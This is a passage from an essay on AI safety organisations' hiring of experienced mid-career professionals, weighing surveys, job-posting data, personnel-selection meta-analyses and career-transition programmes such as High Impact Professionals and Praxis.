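One organisation in the study had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions. That person learned what they needed in weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. The case is encouraging, but outside experience is especially useful in that role, and one success is little evidence of how often such hires fail. Participants disagreed about research managers, who support researchers and keep their projects on course. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought that context takes weeks to acquire and seniority matters more.

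The managers also disagreed about what a candidate must have on arrival. Some put alignment first, because they think they can teach context but can't easily fix a lack of commitment. They would accept someone who cares about AI risk but knows little about the field, and they would expect skilled but uncommitted staff to make poor decisions about the mission. Others put competence first and think too much screening for alignment drives away capable people. They would expect committed but unskilled staff to do the work badly. Linnik and Ismaili found no systematic test of either prediction.

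Neither position justifies rejecting someone only because they lack context, but managers may do so if they mistake that for a lack of concern. The vocabulary of AI safety is changing as the field grows beyond EA, and newcomers may care a great deal without knowing how insiders express it. Someone who has learned the vocabulary may also sound more committed than they are. So a manager who sincerely puts alignment first can end up selecting for familiarity with the vocabulary.

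Leong doubted that weeks would be enough. He thought it would take far more individual mentoring than anyone provides, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. He was especially sceptical about strategy because, he argued, people in AI safety have very different views of the world, and a newcomer can reduce these to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. He said he had made this mistake himself. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy and was speaking for himself, raised a similar doubt under gergo's post. He wrote that someone from quantitative finance or venture capital might have excellent skills for grantmaking, but would probably also need to understand the funding landscape and the strengths and weaknesses of different theories of change (explanations of how a project is supposed to achieve its aim). He thought this could take much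 longer than learning the main concepts and organisations.

These estimates refer to different levels of knowledge. When Linnik asked Leong what level he would expect and how it would vary between roles, Leong offered to talk about it later. Even within grantmaking, the knowledge needed depends on the task. The writer Scott Alexander commented on Muehlhauser's post that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, temporarily hires people who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, nearly all of that fund's grants respond to applications. Much of the work he was hiring for involves finding a gap in the field, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder, which he said takes far more time and context.

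But his own graduates' progress suggests that the learning time isn't enormous. If they became useful grantmakers within 18 months, an experienced investor shouldn't need much longer, unless the graduates had already spent years reading about AI safety. Zurek had been involved in the field for only four months when the review of its talent needs appeared, and warned readers that inexperience might have led to mistakes. But Zurek had already organised an EA community and took part in a full-time fellowship with a mentor, which is more help than most mid-career professionals get.

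David Kristoffersson, the hiring manager, takes a position between the two sides. In a comment on gergo's post, he wrote that he had thought EA and AI safety groups hired too many insiders, so he had looked for ways to recruit more widely without losing focus on the mission. He expects candidates to understand existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and the idea that AI might develop very fast, but they don't need to know the phrase "takeoff speed". He added that jargon signals membership in a group and can exclude outsiders even when ordinary words would do.

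An employer could follow this approach by asking the hospital director how her plans would change if AI took six months instead of twenty years to go from human ability to far beyond it. She could give a thoughtful answer without knowing any jargon, and the employer would learn something about her concern and her judgement. That might be enough for a job in operations, but to choose which new organisations to fund, she would still have to learn what people had already tried and why it had failed. Kristoffersson agrees that the knowledge required depends partly on the role and its seniority.

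## What surveys, job postings and recruitment programmes show

### Whom employers say they want

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others, which suggests they see some value in experience. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with money to grow can't take on many beginners. These organisations look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start.

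Interviewees thought AI was making this worse. They said senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Coding tools have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the remark about bad code may be out of date, but that improvement would also make the need for junior people fall sooner.

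The senior people these employers lack are mostly researchers who already know AI safety. When assessing candidates, employers most trusted having worked with them or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Someone from outside the field, such as a hospital operations director, can offer neither. An employer may therefore badly need senior staff and still search only among people its own staff know.

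Two kinds of job in the MATS interviews do call for experience gained outside AI safety. Governance employers most lacked people who combined policy knowledge with direct experience of government, which teaches much that people can't learn by reading. The leading AI companies need senior software engineers with years in industry to build safety research into their products, though they mostly fill these roles by transferring engineers they already employ. MATS held few governance interviews and describes its report as a synthesis of impressions.

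BlueDot spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations, who were more openly interested in outsiders. They look for people with an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere and real concern about AI risk. BlueDot's sample profiles include a policy lead who has worked directly with government and a communications lead who has managed large budgets. But "a few impressive projects" could also count as a strong record, so a talented 26-year-old might qualify too.

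Some employers ask for much less experience. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several said that, outside technical research, talent or one to three years spent building a relevant skill could be enough when combined with a BlueDot course or a fellowship. In the newsletter, 80,000 Hours told job hunters that they don't need ten years or more. It was trying to encourage them, and employers may prefer more than the minimum they accept. Still, the answers suggest that experienced applicants often compete with people who have worked for two years. The profiles these leaders found hardest to fill included chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, two areas where a long career ought to help.

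An earlier survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2024, covered 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of EA community-building organisations, which are not typical AI safety employers. Respondents were asked how much money would make up for leaving a post unfilled. Their answers averaged about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Across the survey's questions about the value of a hire, they valued senior hires at a median of four to five times as much as junior ones. Rethink Priorities thought this gap was probably wider than the gap in pay.

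The same people valued their first choice for a senior post about $455,000 above their second choice. On these averages, the second choice is worth about $995,000 more than leaving the post empty, or more than two-thirds of the first choice's value. That supports the career changers who thought employers were too willing to leave posts empty. But respondents found the questions hard, their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and a few very high answers can pull up an average. A "senior hire" in this survey could also be someone who had spent eight years in EA. Among the survey's statements about AI safety, respondents agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into EA, though they could agree with that without being willing to hire such people themselves.

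### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements are a better guide than surveys to what employers ask of applicants. On 17 June 2026, an author known only as bg820 collected 69 vacancies directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), 46% of these vacancies (about 32) had a senior title. Only 6% (about four) were open to beginners, meaning that the title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or the employer asked for at most two years' experience.

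The 46% figure exaggerates the demand for people with long careers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counts any job title with a word such as "manager", "lead", "staff" or "founding" as senior, so the total would include a 27-year-old programme manager. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four, which someone who joined an AI safety organisation straight from university could reach at 26. The sample is also lopsided. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 24 posts at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and 15 at the Center for AI Safety, together more than half the total. Redwood Research and the governance institute GovAI are missing.

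The 80,000 Hours job board covers far more employers. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that most of its AI-related jobs from the previous two years were for people with either one to four or five to nine years' experience, with fewer for beginners or senior people. The apparent conflict with the snapshot could be a matter of definition, because a team lead with six years' experience is senior by title but mid-career by years. Both sources show few jobs for beginners. Neither measures demand for senior people well, because so many senior posts never reach a job board. 80,000 Hours also says employers often tell it they would love to hire people with decades of experience.

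Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses three years of data from the same board to examine the skills employers want. Of the 349 leadership posts, 52% were tagged for management, 36% for operations, 34% for policy, 27% for strategy and only 9% for research. Zurek concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach.

Many experienced outsiders have these skills, so this is the best evidence from job postings that the field needs what they can do. But the job board's tags cover only the main skills, not knowledge of AI safety or concern about AI's risks. A post with a "management" tag may still require years in the field. The data also include jobs at AI companies, universities and governments, which may hire quite differently from a six-person non-profit.

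### What predicts good work

Psychologists' research on which facts about applicants predict their later performance offers some evidence on whether experienced outsiders would do these jobs well. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 81 samples of workers. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, experience gained before joining an organisation had a correlation of only 0.06 with job performance and 0.00 with whether people left. Counting only relevant experience raised the figure for performance to 0.07. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, but few studies had looked at this.

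Other selection methods predict performance better. The correlations below come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column converts each correlation into a comparison of two random applicants, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| What the employer uses | Correlation with job performance | How often the higher scorer performs better |
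|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same job-related questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

So an employer who always picked the applicant with more years of experience would do little better than one who tossed a coin. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors suggested a reason in LSE Business Review: most measures count time in a job, not how well the person did it. In *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), he said employers need better ways to measure experience; he didn't recommend disregarding it. An employer would learn little from the hospital director's twenty years alone, but could learn a lot by asking what went wrong in her department and how she fixed it.

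Critics therefore can't treat a long CV as proof that someone would do well. Employers shouldn't assume that three years in a student AI safety group prove much either, since those years are also experience gained before the job. The research can measure performance only among people who were hired, most of whom could presumably do the job, so it can't show what would happen if an organisation put someone who had never managed anybody in charge of thirty staff.

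The evidence on fit is less favourable to employers. *Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) reviewed 172 studies of how well people match their jobs, organisations, colleagues and supervisors. Fit with an organisation, which most researchers measure as similarity of values, had a correlation of 0.61 with an employer's intention to hire but 0.07 with overall performance. Its correlation was 0.27 with helping colleagues and other work outside the job description, and 0.51 with commitment to the organisation.

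Much of that last figure reflects impressions of fit. When researchers asked people directly how well a candidate fitted, fit correlated at 0.50 with job offers, but when they compared the candidate's characteristics with the organisation's, the correlation was 0.03. If AI safety managers resemble the ones in these studies, they may mostly be choosing people who seem to share their values, while believing that these people actually do.

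People who share an organisation's values tend to stay longer, as defenders of current hiring would expect, but the effect is modest. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of −0.14 between fit and leaving. In *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (2006), Arthur, Bell and colleagues put the strength of that relationship at 0.24, based on only eight samples, and the correlation between fit and performance at 0.15. They were wary of using fit to choose staff without better evidence that it matters for the work.

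However, none of these studies measured concern about AI risk, which is narrower than fit. A supervisor's rating in an ordinary company also wouldn't show whether a grantmaker had funded the right project. Fit research therefore weakens the case for hiring people who feel familiar, but it has little bearing on Leong's argument about what employees do after they leave.

The figure for job knowledge helps the defenders, as long as the test covers knowledge the job requires. It would be reasonable to test applicants for a policy post on how a bill becomes law, but not on who spoke at last year's retreat. Sackett and colleagues also note that such tests don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they start. If senior professionals can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, as some managers in *AI safety is maturing* believe, testing that knowledge when they apply would reject people for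 a gap they could soon fill.

The field's habit of using work tests has reasonable support, though less than it once seemed to. The standard estimate of the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance used to be 0.54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much for studies covering a narrower range of people than the applicant pool. Results also vary by setting. Structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42, but in about a tenth of settings it would be below 0.18, so an employer can use a good method and still run it badly.

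### Programmes for experienced people

Several organisations try to bring in experienced people. The best documented is High Impact Professionals, whose free six-week Impact Accelerator Program accepts mid-career and senior people who are sympathetic to EA. Each week, participants spend two or three hours reading and working on a career plan, and another hour and a half discussing their plans and obstacles online in a small group. They also talk one-to-one with facilitators and other participants, and can attend group sessions in the months afterwards.

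High Impact Professionals reports that 38 of the first 143 participants in its programme (27%) had moved into what it considers high-impact careers by spring 2025. A year later, the total was 79 of 359 (22%). Subtracting the earlier figures leaves 41 moves among the 216 people who joined later (19%). The lower rate may not mean the programme became less effective, because later participants had roughly a year at most to find a new role.

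The 41 moves are also only a net change. Some of the first 143 people may have changed career during that year, and High Impact Professionals said in its summary of 2025 that it had removed a small number of earlier moves that never happened. If ten of the first 143 had changed career that year and no earlier moves had been removed, the later group would account for only 31 moves, or 14%.

These totals cover every cause that the group considers important. People went to the charity evaluator GiveWell and to Malaria Consortium as well as to MATS, and starting a company to give away the profits also counts, so the number who entered AI safety could be a small part of the 79. There is also no comparison group, and people who sign up for six weeks of career planning already want to change career. If 15% of them would have moved anyway, the programme caused about 25 of the 79 moves. But the programme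 doesn't cost much. High Impact Professionals ran all its programmes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, and estimates that they produced 16.2 times as much value as they cost. That estimate also depends on assumptions about what people would have done otherwise.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites MATS's figure that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. That figure is an unfair benchmark for the accelerator, because MATS is highly selective and its participants spend months on AI safety research, while the accelerator takes a few hours a week and covers many causes.

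Successif focuses on AI risk and gives free individual advice. It has held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. It says certain patterns helped most of them succeed, but doesn't define success or give a placement rate. Its examples mostly show how important contacts are. One client spoke to about 100 people before a referral led to a suitable job. Another volunteered for four organisations that hadn't advertised for help, and was eventually invited to join an advisory board. Successif also warns clients not to keep taking courses just because studying feels safer than approaching employers.

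BlueDot's career transition grants help people pay for a move into AI safety and can reassure them that they are wanted there. But the grants don't create vacancies, and they reach only people who have already thought about changing career.

Kairos and Constellation present their Generator Residency, the newest programme, chiefly as a way for "competent junior people" to gain skills and credentials, although their announcement lists senior operations staff with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity among the hardest people to find. They planned to take 15 to 30 residents from mid-June to late August 2026, give them mentors and project budgets, and have them run projects such as a conference or a recruitment service for small organisations. They hope most residents who want jobs will be placed within a year of the programme's end, so the results won't be complete until August 2027.

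This emphasis may exist partly because young people are easier to reach. *Talent Constraints* notes that Kairos had only three employees until spring 2026 while supporting AI safety groups at universities. It adds that these groups reach large numbers of students and give their organisers experience. Nobody has built anything similar for people in their forties, who are mostly not on campuses.

A 2026 proposal is to find experienced people individually instead. This is the workshop plan that Leong criticised for removing obstacles that test commitment. It is modelled on Praxis, an event organised by two people from the Generator Residency. The organisers searched a decade of competition results for the most successful debaters and invited them directly, with no application form. The debaters did some reading, spent two days hearing from people in AI safety, and then got help applying for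 jobs.

The proposal would do the same for mathematicians, physicists and communications professionals. Workshops would cover several kinds of AI risk, because different risks persuade different people. Participants who decided to move into the field could get a transition grant, and organisers would match them with a co-founder or advisers who already knew it. With that help, an experienced manager could run an organisation without having to set its whole strategy in the first year. The plan also fits the research on selection fairly well, since organisers would choose people for their achievements rather than their years of experience.

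Debaters are unusually easy to find, however, because their results are public. Nobody publishes rankings of hospital operations directors, so recruiters would have to rely on job titles or on recommendations, probably from people they already knew. Many champions of the past decade probably competed as students and may still be early in their careers, which would make Praxis a poor test of recruiting people with twenty years' experience. Leong worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. When the proposal appeared, the organisers of Praxis were still helping interested debaters with their applications.
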